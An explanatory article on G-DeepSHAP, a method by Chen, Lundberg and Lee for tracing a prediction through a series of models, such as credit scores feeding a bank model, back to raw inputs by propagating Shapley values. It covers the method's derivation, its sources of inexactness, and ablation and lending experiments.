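# Scott Lundberg, Hugh Chen and Su-In Lee on explaining a series of models with Shapley values

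## Why is a series of models hard to explain?

A series of models is a chain of two or more predictive models in which the outputs of one are inputs to the next. For example, a bank's model may use an applicant's bank statements and credit score to predict whether they will repay a loan, and the credit score often comes from another company's model. If the bank refuses the loan and explains only its own model, the applicant may learn just that their credit score mattered. This explanation is accurate but nearly useless, because it doesn't show whether a late payment, a new account or an error in the file lowered the score. The applicant therefore doesn't know what to change or dispute.

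Hugh Chen, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, three machine learning researchers, developed a way to trace a prediction made by a series of models back to the original inputs. They gave the method its current form and its name, G-DeepSHAP, in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (2022). It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work, and it passes credit for the prediction backwards from the last model to the first.

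### Where such chains occur

The 2022 article names three kinds of series. One is stacked generalization, in which several models (the base-learners) each make a prediction and another model (the meta-learner) learns to combine their predictions, usually to improve accuracy.

Another is neural feature extraction, in which a neural network turns raw data into a list of numbers and a second model makes its prediction from that list. Chen's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions*, describes an example from surgery. A separate network took in the past sixty minutes of readings for each of a patient's physiological signals. Chen removed each network's output layer and fed the 200 values of its last hidden layer to gradient boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it. The trees then forecast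 events such as low blood oxygen within the next five minutes. An explanation of the trees alone would give credit to hidden values, such as value 57 of some network, which an anaesthetist could not interpret.

Consumer scores, such as the bank's credit score, are the remaining kind. Companies also sell fraud scores and health risk scores, and they build them from a great deal of data. Chen and colleagues cite a 2014 study by the US Federal Trade Commission in which a single data broker held 3,000 data segments on nearly every American consumer. These scores are hard to explain partly because different companies own the models. The bank cannot inspect the credit company's model, and the credit company has no reason to share it.

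### Dividing one prediction among its inputs

A *feature attribution* is a number for each input that shows how much it moved one prediction up or down. The case whose prediction needs explaining is the *explicand*. Every attribution measures this movement by comparing the explicand with a *baseline*, which is another case, real or artificial, such as an applicant who received the loan. A set of such cases is a *baseline distribution*.

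Attribution is easy when a model is a weighted sum of its inputs. Each input's credit is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. Attribution is harder when inputs interact, because the effect of changing one then depends on whether the others have already changed.

Game theory has a standard answer, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Chen illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Write $D$ for the set of all employees and $v(S)$ for the profit when only the group $S$ turns up. The Shapley value of employee $i$ is

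$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the profit player $i$ adds by joining group $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value is a player's average contribution over all these orders.

Two inputs are enough to see it work. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used a toy "sickness score" that is 5 if a patient has either a fever or a cough, 2 if they have both, and 0 if they have neither. Take a patient with both symptoms as the explicand and a patient with neither as the baseline. If fever joins first, it raises the score from 0 to 5, a contribution of 5. If cough is already there, fever lowers the score from 5 to 2, a contribution of −3. Hence

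$$\phi_{\text{fever}}=\tfrac12(5-0)+\tfrac12(2-5)=1,$$

and by the same sum cough also gets 1. Alone, each symptom is worth 5. Together they score 8 less than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value charges half of that shortfall to each. Lundberg and Lee put this problem to 30 people on a crowdsourcing site and reported that their most common answer agreed much better with the Shapley division than with those of rival methods. Thirty people and a toy problem are thin support for a claim about human intuition, but the arithmetic does not depend on them.

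The two credits add up to 2, which is the explicand's score minus the baseline's. This property is *efficiency*. For a model $f$ with $m$ inputs, an explicand $x^e$ and a single baseline $x^b$, it reads

$$\phi_1+\phi_2+\dots+\phi_m=f(x^e)-f(x^b).$$

With a baseline distribution, the average prediction over the baselines replaces $f(x^b)$. Other rules for sharing credit are also efficient, but only the Shapley value satisfies both efficiency and a set of further axioms, including symmetry (players who always contribute equally get equal credit) and monotonicity (a player who always contributes more in one game than in another gets at least as much credit in the first game).

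Efficiency matters more for a series of models than for a single model. It ensures that the bank's explanation assigns the credit score a definite amount, in the units of the bank's prediction, which can be divided further among the inputs behind the score.

### What it means for an input to be absent

An employee can stay at home. An input usually cannot, since most models need a value for every input before they return anything. To apply the Shapley value, one must therefore decide what $v(S)$ means when only the inputs in $S$ are "present", and there are two main ways to do it:

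$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x^e_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x^e_S)\bigr].$$

The *observational* version on the left averages the model's output over cases that are plausible given the inputs already known. If the explicand's weight is known and their body mass index (BMI) is not, it considers only values of BMI that fit that weight. The *interventional* version on the right ignores such correlations. It keeps the explicand's values for the inputs in $S$, fills in the rest from a baseline, runs the model on the spliced case, and averages over all the baselines. (Chen's dissertation uses the names "conditional" and "marginal" for the same pair.)

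The choice between the interventional and observational readings can greatly change an explanation. Chen gives an example with the model $f=x_1+2x_2$ and a third input, $x_3$, which the model does not use but which has a correlation of 0.99 with $x_2$. Each input has a mean of 0 and a value of 1 in the explicand. On the interventional reading, $x_2$ gets 2 and $x_3$ gets 0. On the observational reading, learning that $x_3=1$ before learning $x_2$ raises the expected value of $x_2$ to 0.99 and so the expected output by 1.98, while learning it after $x_2$ adds nothing. The average of the two is 0.99, so $x_3$ gets almost half of the 2 that $x_2$ got on the interventional reading, and $x_2$ keeps 1.01.

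The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to survey records of 25,535 Americans, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out BMI. BMI still received credit under observational Shapley values, but not under interventional ones.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee chose the interventional version for G-DeepSHAP, and their 2022 article gives two main reasons. Interventional values credit only inputs that the model uses, which makes them better for finding faults in a bad model. Observational values can also credit an input that is only correlated with one the model uses, and they don't distinguish the two cases. Interventional values are also far easier to estimate, because they need only spliced cases and an average, whereas researchers have proposed at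 least half a dozen ways of estimating the observational expectation and agree on none of them.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) were blunter in their earlier preprint, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, where they wrote that they focused on the interventional approach because it was closest to their method and did not require estimating the joint distribution of the inputs. The method needs interventional values because these split into an average over single baselines, and its backward pass handles one baseline at a time. That is a good engineering reason, but it does not show that interventional values are right for every purpose.

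In their 2020 paper, Chen, Lundberg, Lee and a fourth researcher argued that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the application. They preferred interventional values for explaining a refused loan. They trained a model of default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, then set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average one by one, up to ten of them. The predicted risk fell much faster under the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's interventional value is exactly the change that results from setting it to the average. Observational values did better in a biological test, in which the researchers simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational values recovered more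 of the 40 true genes because they spread credit to the ones the model had dropped. For anyone who wants the benefits of both, the researchers suggested changing the model by using a form of regularization that keeps correlated genes together, which lets interventional values spread the credit as well.

The interventional choice still has two drawbacks. Splicing can produce impossible people, with one person's height and another's weight, and a model's output on such cases may be arbitrary. The second drawback matters directly for lending. A model without access to an applicant's race may still depend on a close proxy for it. Observational values can expose this by giving credit to the excluded attribute, whereas interventional values credit the proxy, which the reader must then recognise as one. The 2022 article presents G-DeepSHAP as a help against hidden discrimination in consumer scores.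 I don't dispute that seeing the proxy is better than seeing only the score, but this is a weaker safeguard than the article's description suggests.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial, and computes both.

### Why the existing tools fell short

Many Shapley-based tools existed. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) counted 24 distinct algorithms and sorted them by how they remove inputs and how they keep the calculation manageable. The calculation is hard because the number of groups $S$ doubles with every added input. A mortality dataset that Lundberg, Chen and Lee used in their early tests has 79 inputs, which gives about $6\times10^{23}$ groups.

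Model-agnostic methods get round this by sampling. They treat the whole chain as a black box, alter the inputs many times and record the outputs. KernelSHAP samples groups of inputs and fits a weighted regression to the results; IME samples orders in which the inputs are added; LIME fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one near the sample being explained. All three can explain a series, but their answers vary from run to run. Steadier answers take more queries, each of which runs every model in the chain. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, add that this variation makes it hard to know when to stop sampling. Whoever runs the queries also needs access to all the models at once, which the bank does not have.

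Model-specific methods are fast because they exploit the structure of one type of model. TreeSHAP computes exact interventional values for decision trees by working through the leaves, in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of baselines. Applied to the bank's model, it gives the credit score a value but doesn't divide that value among the inputs used to calculate the score. DeepLIFT, a 2017 method, passes differences from a baseline backwards through the layers of a neural network, but it has no rule for trees. If a neural network feeds a tree model, neither method alone can explain the whole series.

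The gap was somewhat narrower than the 2022 article's introduction implies. In 2019, Merrill and colleagues published Generalized Integrated Gradients, which also aimed to explain mixed chains. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this the same year, but objected that the method integrates along a path between baseline and explicand, which can be slow or imprecise, and that it approximates a different quantity, the Aumann–Shapley value.

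### How the work developed

This line of work began in 2017, when Lundberg and Lee, both then at the University of Washington, introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They defined SHAP values observationally, but in practice approximated them by assuming independent inputs, which yields interventional values. They also sketched DeepSHAP, an adaptation of DeepLIFT that used the average input as its only baseline.

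The 2019 workshop paper, motivated by healthcare, replaced that single baseline with a distribution and extended the method to mixed chains. Chen's dissertation presents the series method as a generalization of the surgical work, in which tree models took the outputs of neural networks as input. A longer preprint, titled *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Local Feature Attributions*, followed on 30 April 2021. Its abstract opened with ensembles and feature extractors. By the October revision, "Shapley Values" had replaced "Local Feature Attributions" in the title, and the abstract emphasized chains of models owned by separate institutions, especially in finance. *Nature Communications* published the article on 3 August 2022. The workshop paper and the October preprint still call the extended method DeepSHAP. The article introduced the name G-DeepSHAP, for "Generalized DeepSHAP",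 which avoids confusion with the 2017 version.

According to the preprint, Chen contributed to study design, data analysis and writing, Lundberg to data analysis and writing, and Lee to study design and writing. Chen and Lee were at the University of Washington; Lundberg had moved to Microsoft Research by the time of the workshop paper. Chen's main contribution to the earlier TreeSHAP project, according to the dissertation, was the exact algorithm for interventional values, which G-DeepSHAP uses for every tree model in a chain.

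## How does the method pass credit backwards, and how exact is it?

G-DeepSHAP explains the last model in a series first, then works backwards one model at a time, turning the credit for each intermediate value into credit for the inputs behind it. In a made-up loan example, an applicant's credit score is 40 points lower than a baseline applicant's, and this lowers the bank model's predicted chance of repayment by 8 percentage points, or 0.2 percentage points for each point of the score. If the credit company attributes 30 of the 40 points to a late payment and 10 to a new account, the late payment lowered the prediction by 6 percentage points and the new account lowered it by 2.

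### The backward pass for one baseline

For one explicand and one baseline, the procedure has four steps.

1. Explain the last model, so that each of its inputs receives credit for part of the change in the prediction.
2. Divide each intermediate value's credit by the change in that value between baseline and explicand. This gives a rate, like the 0.2 above.
3. Go to the model before. For each of its inputs, multiply the input's attribution for each intermediate value by that value's rate, and add up the products.
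4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the credit reaches the raw inputs.

In the 2022 article, Chen and colleagues write this as a recursion. Let $h_1,\dots,h_k$ be the models in order, and let $f_i$ be the result of running the first $i$ of them. Then

$$\psi^k=\hat\phi(h_k,x^e,x^b),$$
$$\psi^i=\hat\phi(h_i,x^e,x^b)\,\bigl(\psi^{i+1}\oslash\,(f_i(x^e)-f_i(x^b))\bigr),\qquad i=k-1,\dots,1.$$

Here $\hat\phi(h_i,x^e,x^b)$ is a table of attributions for model $h_i$ alone, with a row for each input and a column for each output. The symbol $\oslash$ means element-by-element division, and anything divided by 0 is taken to be 0. The final attributions are $\psi^1$. Each earlier result $\psi^i$ is also an explanation, in terms of the values that enter model $h_i$.

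The method for computing the table depends on the type of model. For a linear model, the table is each weight times the change in its input, which is exact. Interventional TreeSHAP gives exact values for trees, and DeepLIFT gives approximate values for neural networks.

Companies that own different models can split the calculation without showing each other the models. The bank tells the credit company how much credit the score received, and the credit company divides that credit among its own inputs. But step 2 happens separately for each baseline, so the bank must send one number per baseline rather than an average, and both companies need data on the same baseline applicants.

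The division in step 2 comes from DeepLIFT. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, defined a *multiplier* $m(x\to y)$ as the contribution of $x$ to the change in $y$, divided by the change in $x$. If $x$ affects $z$ through the intermediate values $y_1,y_2,\dots$, multipliers combine by a chain rule, much as derivatives do:

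$$m(x\to z)=m(x\to y_1)\,m(y_1\to z)+m(x\to y_2)\,m(y_2\to z)+\dots$$

Multipliers capture effects that derivatives miss. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is a common neural-network function that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 but levels off at $x=1$. The slope at the explicand, $x=2$, is 0, so a method that uses only that slope gives $x$ no credit, while DeepLIFT gives it the full 1. Finite differences are even more important for trees, because a tree's output is flat everywhere except where it jumps. The chain rule is still used for neural networks. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains vision models through concepts, bases one of its variants on it.

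### Why average over baselines?

G-DeepSHAP repeats the backward pass for every baseline and averages the results. This is the right order of operations for interventional Shapley values, because $v_{\text{int}}(S)$ is already an average over baselines and the Shapley formula only adds, subtracts and weights such values. One can just as well apply the formula to each of the $n$ baselines $b_1,\dots,b_n$ alone, which gives input $i$ the values $\phi_i(b_1),\dots,\phi_i(b_n)$, and average afterwards:

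$$\phi_i=\frac{\phi_i(b_1)+\dots+\phi_i(b_n)}{n}.$$

The 2017 version of DeepSHAP averaged the baseline inputs and compared the explicand with that average, which can give quite different answers from comparing it with each baseline and averaging the results. Suppose a tree adds 10 to a risk score for smokers, with smoking coded as 1, not smoking as 0, and a split at 0.5. The explicand smokes, and so do 40% of the baselines. Smoking gets a credit of 10 in comparisons with the 60% who don't smoke and 0 in the rest, so the correct average is 6. The average input is 0.4, which falls on the non-smoking side of the split, so the 2017 approach gives 10. If 60% of the baselines smoked, the correct value would be 4 and the 2017 approach would give 0. For a linear model the two approaches agree, because the average difference from the baselines equals the difference from their average.

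Shrikumar and colleagues had already suggested averaging over several baselines as a rule of thumb, and tried it on DNA with shuffled copies of each sequence. Chen and colleagues justified the averaging with a proof in their 2019 workshop paper, but the proof covers only exact single-baseline Shapley values. If the backward pass gives wrong values for individual baselines, the errors may not cancel. In 2022 the researchers found that 1,000 baselines gave consistent attributions, but a biased method can also give consistent results.

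To show that the baseline matters, they trained an image network on CIFAR10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The network reached 75.56% test accuracy. They then explained its output for three pictures of black objects (a plane, a horse and an ostrich, according to the 2021 preprint by Chen and colleagues). With a single all-black image as the baseline, dark pixels got very little credit, even though they made up much of each object. With 1,000 random training images as baselines, dark pixels got a large share. IME and integrated gradients, two other attribution methods, showed the same bias with a black baseline.

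The first half of this result was inevitable, because a black pixel doesn't differ from a black baseline and so gets exactly 0 credit no matter what the network does with it. The demonstration shows a defect of the black baseline, but it doesn't show that the other attributions are accurate. The researchers had no correct answer to compare them with and called them "more sensible" by eye. But a black baseline still suits someone who wants to compare a picture with nothing instead of with other pictures. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it because it represents the absence of any object.

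### Splitting the credit inside a neural network

A neuron computes a weighted sum $h=b+\sum_i w_ix_i$ and then applies a nonlinear function $g$, such as ReLU. DeepLIFT has to divide the change in $g$ among the inputs. Write $h^e$ and $h^b$ for the sum at the explicand and the baseline, and $\Delta x_i$ for the change in input $i$. The *rescale rule* is

$$\phi(x_i)=\bigl(g(h^e)-g(h^b)\bigr)\,\frac{w_i\,\Delta x_i}{h^e-h^b}.$$

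Each input's share of the change in $g$ is the same as its share of the change in the sum. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a one-group approximation to the Shapley value. The rule treats all the inputs as a single player, gives that player the whole change (which is trivially exact), and then divides it among the inputs in proportion to their shares of the change in the sum. They wrote in 2019 that the proportional step is "clearly an approximation".

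DeepLIFT's alternative, the *RevealCancel* rule, uses two groups: inputs that push the sum up, by $\Delta^+$ in total, and inputs that push it down, by $\Delta^-$. It computes the exact Shapley values of this two-player game. The upward group gets

$$\tfrac12\bigl[g(h^b+\Delta^+)-g(h^b)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[g(h^b+\Delta^++\Delta^-)-g(h^b+\Delta^-)\bigr],$$

and its members share this in proportion to their pushes. One could use more groups, and with one group per input the answer would be exact for that neuron, but the cost grows exponentially with the number of groups.

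In a small test, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared three rules with exact Shapley values on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+100)$. They set the baseline to zero and drew 100 explicands with inputs between −1,000 and 1,000. A modified RevealCancel rule came much closer to the exact values than the rescale rule, and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel. G-DeepSHAP still uses the rescale rule, which is simpler and takes less computation. RevealCancel can also give credit to noise. In their DNA experiments, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner results by keeping the rescale rule in the early layers and using RevealCancel only in the later, fully connected layer.

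*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that, within one layer, the rescale rule is equivalent to integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along the straight line from baseline to explicand. Integrated gradients corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value. Chen and colleagues' rule therefore gives that value for a single neuron, although one of their objections to Generalized Integrated Gradients was its correspondence to the Aumann–Shapley value.

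### Why the credit adds up

The article's main theorem is that the attributions at every stage add up to the explicand's prediction minus the baseline's. The proof works backwards by induction. The last model's attributions have the right total because the method that explains it is efficient. If an intermediate value changed by $\Delta$ and received credit $c$, the method multiplies the earlier model's attributions for that value by the rate $c/\Delta$. Those attributions add up to $\Delta$, again by efficiency, so after multiplication they add up to $\Delta\times c/\Delta=c$. The total is therefore the same at each stage as at the one after it.

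This only works if $\Delta$ is not 0. When an intermediate value is the same in the explicand and the baseline, the convention sets its rate to 0, and any credit assigned to it is lost. The theorem therefore requires that any such value receive zero credit, a condition that Chen and colleagues do not state.

The methods they use for linear, tree and neural models all meet this condition. The researchers say that any other efficient method could replace these, but efficiency alone isn't enough. For example, Chen's dissertation describes some sampling methods that restore efficiency by spreading the leftover error evenly over all inputs. An unchanged credit score would then receive a little credit, which would be lost at the next step back.

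### Where the attributions are exact and where they are not

If every model in the series is linear, the method gives exact interventional Shapley values. The changes in the intermediate values cancel, so each input's credit is its own change times the product of the weights along a path to the output, summed over all paths. Combining the series into one linear model gives the same result.

Even this can fail when an intermediate value doesn't change. Suppose the first model computes $h=x_1-x_2$ and the second returns $h$. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, $h$ stays at 0, so the recursion gives both inputs 0, while the exact values are 1 and −1. In DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues avoid dividing by tiny changes by using the slope instead. That would give the right answer here, but a tree has no useful slope.

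A tree on top of a linear score is enough to make the method inexact. As an illustration, let $s=x_1+x_2$, and let a tree return 10 if $s$ exceeds 1.5 and $x_3$ exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is $(0,0,0)$ and the explicand is $(1,1,1)$. The tree's output rises only when both $s$ and $x_3$ have changed, so TreeSHAP gives each of them 5. The score rose by 2, so its rate is 2.5, and the final attributions are

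$$(2.5,\ 2.5,\ 5).$$

The output rises only when all three inputs have changed, so they contribute equally and the exact value for each is $10/3$. For inputs of 0 or 1, a single tree that splits on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ can represent the same function, and TreeSHAP would return $10/3$ for each. The method's answer therefore depends on where the series is cut. Both sets of attributions add up to 10, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

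The split of 5 and 5 is fair if the score and $x_3$ are treated as the two inputs to the decision. But a reader of the final explanation would wrongly conclude that $x_3$ mattered twice as much as $x_1$.

Errors can also be much larger than the change in the prediction. Suppose the two models are the same, $x_3$ stays at 1, the explicand is $(x_1,x_2)=(1,\,0.6)$ and the baseline is $(0,\,1.4)$. The score rises from 1.4 to 1.6, crosses the threshold, and receives all 10 units of credit, a rate of $10/0.2=50$ per unit of change in the score. So $x_1$, which rose by 1, gets 50, and $x_2$, which fell by 0.8, gets −40. The exact values are 10 and 0. A single ReLU cannot inflate credit like this because its output never changes by more than its input does, but a tree's output can jump by any amount when a score crosses a threshold. Extending DeepLIFT's rule to trees therefore introduced a new kind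 of error. One baseline near a threshold could distort an average over many baselines.

Cancellation causes the opposite problem. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, again going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the difference stays at 0, so the rescale rule gives both inputs 0. If $x_1$ changes first, it raises the output to 1 and $x_2$ brings it back to 0. If $x_2$ changes first, neither has any effect. The exact values are therefore 0.5 and −0.5, which RevealCancel would find. In a credit score, $x_1$ could be a long record of payments and $x_2$ a recent default, and the rescale rule would assign no importance to either.

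### The objection from implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues raised a closely related objection to DeepLIFT in 2017, in a paper that thanks Lundberg for feedback. They argued that attributions should satisfy *implementation invariance*, which requires two networks that give the same output for every input to get the same attributions, even if they are built differently.

Their counterexample is a pair of networks that always agree:

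$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),$$
$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ differ only in whether they subtract 1 after or before the first ReLU. With baseline $(0,0)$ and explicand $(3,1)$, both outputs go from 0 to 1. The rescale rule gives $(1.5,\,-0.5)$ for $f$ and $(2,\,-1)$ for $g$, but the exact Shapley values are $(1.5,\,-0.5)$ for both.

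Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the chain rule does not hold for finite differences. The inequality they print as proof cancels to an equality, so their argument depends on the counterexample, which is sufficient. They point out that training could produce either network, depending on something as arbitrary as the starting weights. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) gives the same reason for wanting the axiom, because without it attributions may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy the axiom and DeepLIFT among those that don't. Exact SHAP values do satisfy it, but G-DeepSHAP, despite its name, violates it as DeepLIFT does.

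The objection is stronger for a series of models than for a single network, because where one model ends and the next begins often depends on commercial arrangements. Two banks could make identical decisions about an applicant and give different explanations just because one buys its credit score and the other computes everything in a single model.

However, integrated gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, and it can divide credit differently from the Shapley value. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and explicand $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective". G-DeepSHAP's departures from the Shapley value are therefore errors by its designers' standard, but not necessarily by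 other standards.

### What the authors recommend

Chen and colleagues accept the objection. They write in their 2022 article that G-DeepSHAP is biased and may violate axioms such as implementation invariance, but they defend the bias as a trade-off for speed. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021) made a similar trade-off in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, where they built networks that compute Shapley values as part of making a prediction. They proved that a single layer gives exact values, but for stacked layers they proved only that the credit adds up and that absent inputs get none.

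Linear models and trees have fast exact methods, but according to Chen's dissertation, computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

The researchers therefore recommend G-DeepSHAP for debugging models and finding scientific leads to study further, especially when the models are very large. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running to completion a method with stronger guarantees, or using a model simple enough to interpret directly. This advice is in tension with their main example of separately owned models, since a loan decision is high-stakes for the applicant. They answer that neither alternative is feasible there because companies won't share proprietary models. That is a fair argument for using G-DeepSHAP rather than giving no explanation, but an applicant still can't tell whether the attribution for a late payment is slightly wrong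 or, as in the threshold example, five times too large.

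## How does it compare with other methods in tests?

G-DeepSHAP's bias would matter less if its attributions still identified the inputs that most affect a prediction. Chen and colleagues checked this mainly with ablation tests, which replace the inputs a method ranks as most important and measure how much the model's output changes. In their 2022 tests on digit and loan data, G-DeepSHAP roughly matched the best model-agnostic methods and was at least ten times faster. However, ablation tests can miss some of G-DeepSHAP's largest errors.

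### How an ablation test works

The test has four steps.

1. Compute attributions for a set of explicands, and rank each explicand's inputs from the most positive attribution down.
2. Replace each explicand's top-ranked input with a neutral value, such as the average of that input over the baselines.
3. Run the model on the altered cases and record its average output.
4. Replace the next input as well, and repeat.

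If $x_j^{(k)}$ is explicand $j$ after $k$ replacements, the test plots

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_j^{(k)}\bigr)$$

against $k$. Inputs with the most positive attributions should be the ones that raised the prediction, so a good method makes this curve fall early and steeply. A second run starts from the most negative attributions, and there the curve should rise.

The test needs no correct answer to compare with, and it works for any attribution method. It measures how faithful attributions are to the model, not to the world. Chen and colleagues found their attributions did well even on random trees and random networks, which have learned nothing.

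But the test uses only the order and sign of the attributions, not their size. In the earlier threshold example, G-DeepSHAP gave $x_1$ a credit of 50 when the exact value was 10. Resetting $x_1$ to its baseline value drops the output from 10 to 0, which counts in G-DeepSHAP's favor, so the test misses the fivefold error. The test can also miss a wrong ranking. In the example where three inputs should have received equal credit and G-DeepSHAP gave one of them twice as much as the others, resetting any of the three drops the output to 0, so every ranking gets the same perfect score.

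Replacing feature values also creates cases unlike any real one. Suppose a loan applicant has never missed a payment. If the test replaces their percentage of accounts never in arrears with the average, the altered record shows both that they have missed payments on some accounts and that they have never missed one. The model's output for such a record may be arbitrary. Interventional Shapley values have the same weakness, so the test cannot expose it.

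Good scores on such tests may not mean that explanations help people. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value on five risk datasets. They had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review 3,735 cases. One of their other measures was a deletion test, which removes inputs in order of importance and records how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The version with an all-zero baseline did best on this test, but the odds that reviewers called its explanations clear were 43% lower than average. No version reliably improved the reviewers' accuracy, although several made them more confident. The interventional version, which G-DeepSHAP approximates, had no clear effect on accuracy, confidence or clarity.

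The audit did not include G-DeepSHAP, and its reviewers were analysts, not loan applicants. It recommends using deletion scores for debugging, not as evidence that people understand an explanation. Good ablation results therefore support using G-DeepSHAP to debug models, but they are weak evidence that it helps a refused applicant.

### Simulated data and handwritten digits

Chen and colleagues first tested a mixed chain in their 2019 workshop paper. They simulated 1,000 cases, each with 60 inputs in 20 groups of three. Inputs in the same group had a correlation of 0.99, and the outcome was the sum of one input from each group plus a little noise. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network designed for sequences, extracted features from the inputs and passed them to gradient boosted trees.

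The researchers also ran the ablation in reverse, setting every input to its average and then restoring inputs one at a time, from the largest attribution (ignoring sign) to the smallest. As they did so, they measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outcome that the model's predictions account for. Good attributions should make $R^2$ rise quickly. All the methods used 20 baselines. KernelSHAP drew 2,000 samples and IME 4,000. The researchers chose these numbers by checking when the tenth-largest attribution stabilized.

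G-DeepSHAP did slightly better than both, and the researchers suspected that sampling noise had made the other two do worse. The comparison used a single dataset, which was fairly easy for G-DeepSHAP because the outcome was a simple sum. A model that had learned it well would contain few of the interactions that cause G-DeepSHAP's errors.

The 2022 test used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images, to recognise all ten digits. They then removed its output layer and fed the 100 values from its last hidden layer to gradient boosted trees, which learned to tell zeros from other digits with 99.8% accuracy.

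Each method explained five images at a time against the same 100 random baseline images, and each model-agnostic method used 100,000 samples. The researchers replaced the 10% of pixels with the most positive attributions with their average over the baselines, did the same for the 10% with the most negative, and measured the change in the prediction. They repeated this with 20 random sets of five images, each containing at least one zero.

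G-DeepSHAP beat KernelSHAP and LIME and performed about as well as IME. It was about ten times faster than KernelSHAP, the next fastest. KernelSHAP's weaker results may be partly due to its software. Chen and colleagues note in their 2021 preprint that the package's default settings apply regularization, which can shrink attributions. G-DeepSHAP and IME also produced similar pictures. IME estimates the same quantity as G-DeepSHAP without systematic bias, so their agreement is better evidence for G-DeepSHAP than its lead over LIME.

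The size of the speed advantage depends on the settings. Drawing fewer samples could narrow the gap, but the answers would be noisier. The choice of 100,000 samples doesn't fully explain the advantage, since G-DeepSHAP was still several orders of magnitude faster than IME in the lending test, where, according to the preprint, IME used a setting of 100 samples.

Chen and colleagues also cite two outside studies of neural networks. Schwab and Karlen found that the version with many baselines was fast and did well in ablation tests on images. Sixt and colleagues found that many methods that pass credit backwards ignore the later layers of a network, but DeepLIFT does not. The second finding matters for a series of models because a method with that fault could attribute a credit score to its inputs in the same way whatever the bank's model did with the score.

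### The lending experiment

The test closest to the method's main purpose used anonymised applications from real homeowners for home-equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on a borrower's house. The credit-scoring company FICO had released the data for a competition on explainable models. The task is to predict whether an applicant will repay within two years.

The original data included a ready-made outside score called ExternalRiskEstimate. Chen and colleagues removed it because it was opaque, which left 22 inputs, and built their own chain of three models:

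- A "fraud score", from gradient boosted trees, used three inputs: the months since the applicant's oldest account opened, the months since the newest opened, and the number opened in the past year.
- A "credit score", from a neural network, used nine inputs, mostly about missed payments and the length of the credit record.
- The bank's model, also gradient boosted trees, used the two scores and the remaining ten inputs.

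The bank's model had an AUC of 0.681, which means that 68.1% of the time it ranks a random applicant who repaid as safer than a random one who did not. Guessing would give 50%.

The simulation differs from real lending in two important ways. No companies took part, so the researchers held all three models and all the data. They also trained both scores to predict the same repayment outcome as the bank's model, so the "fraud score" was never trained on cases of fraud, and the chain was a stacked ensemble with its inputs divided between the base models. A real fraud score has a different target and different training data, and it may well cover people who never applied to the bank.

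In a real exchange, the bank would send each score company one number per baseline applicant. The companies could average their attributions over the baselines before replying, and the bank would combine the replies with the attributions for its own ten inputs. With this experiment's 100 baselines, the credit-score company would receive 100 numbers about an applicant and return nine.

The researchers explained predictions for 1,000 applicants against 100 baseline applicants and replaced up to five inputs for each. G-DeepSHAP performed almost as well as KernelSHAP and IME, which did best. It did much better than LIME and was about ten times faster.

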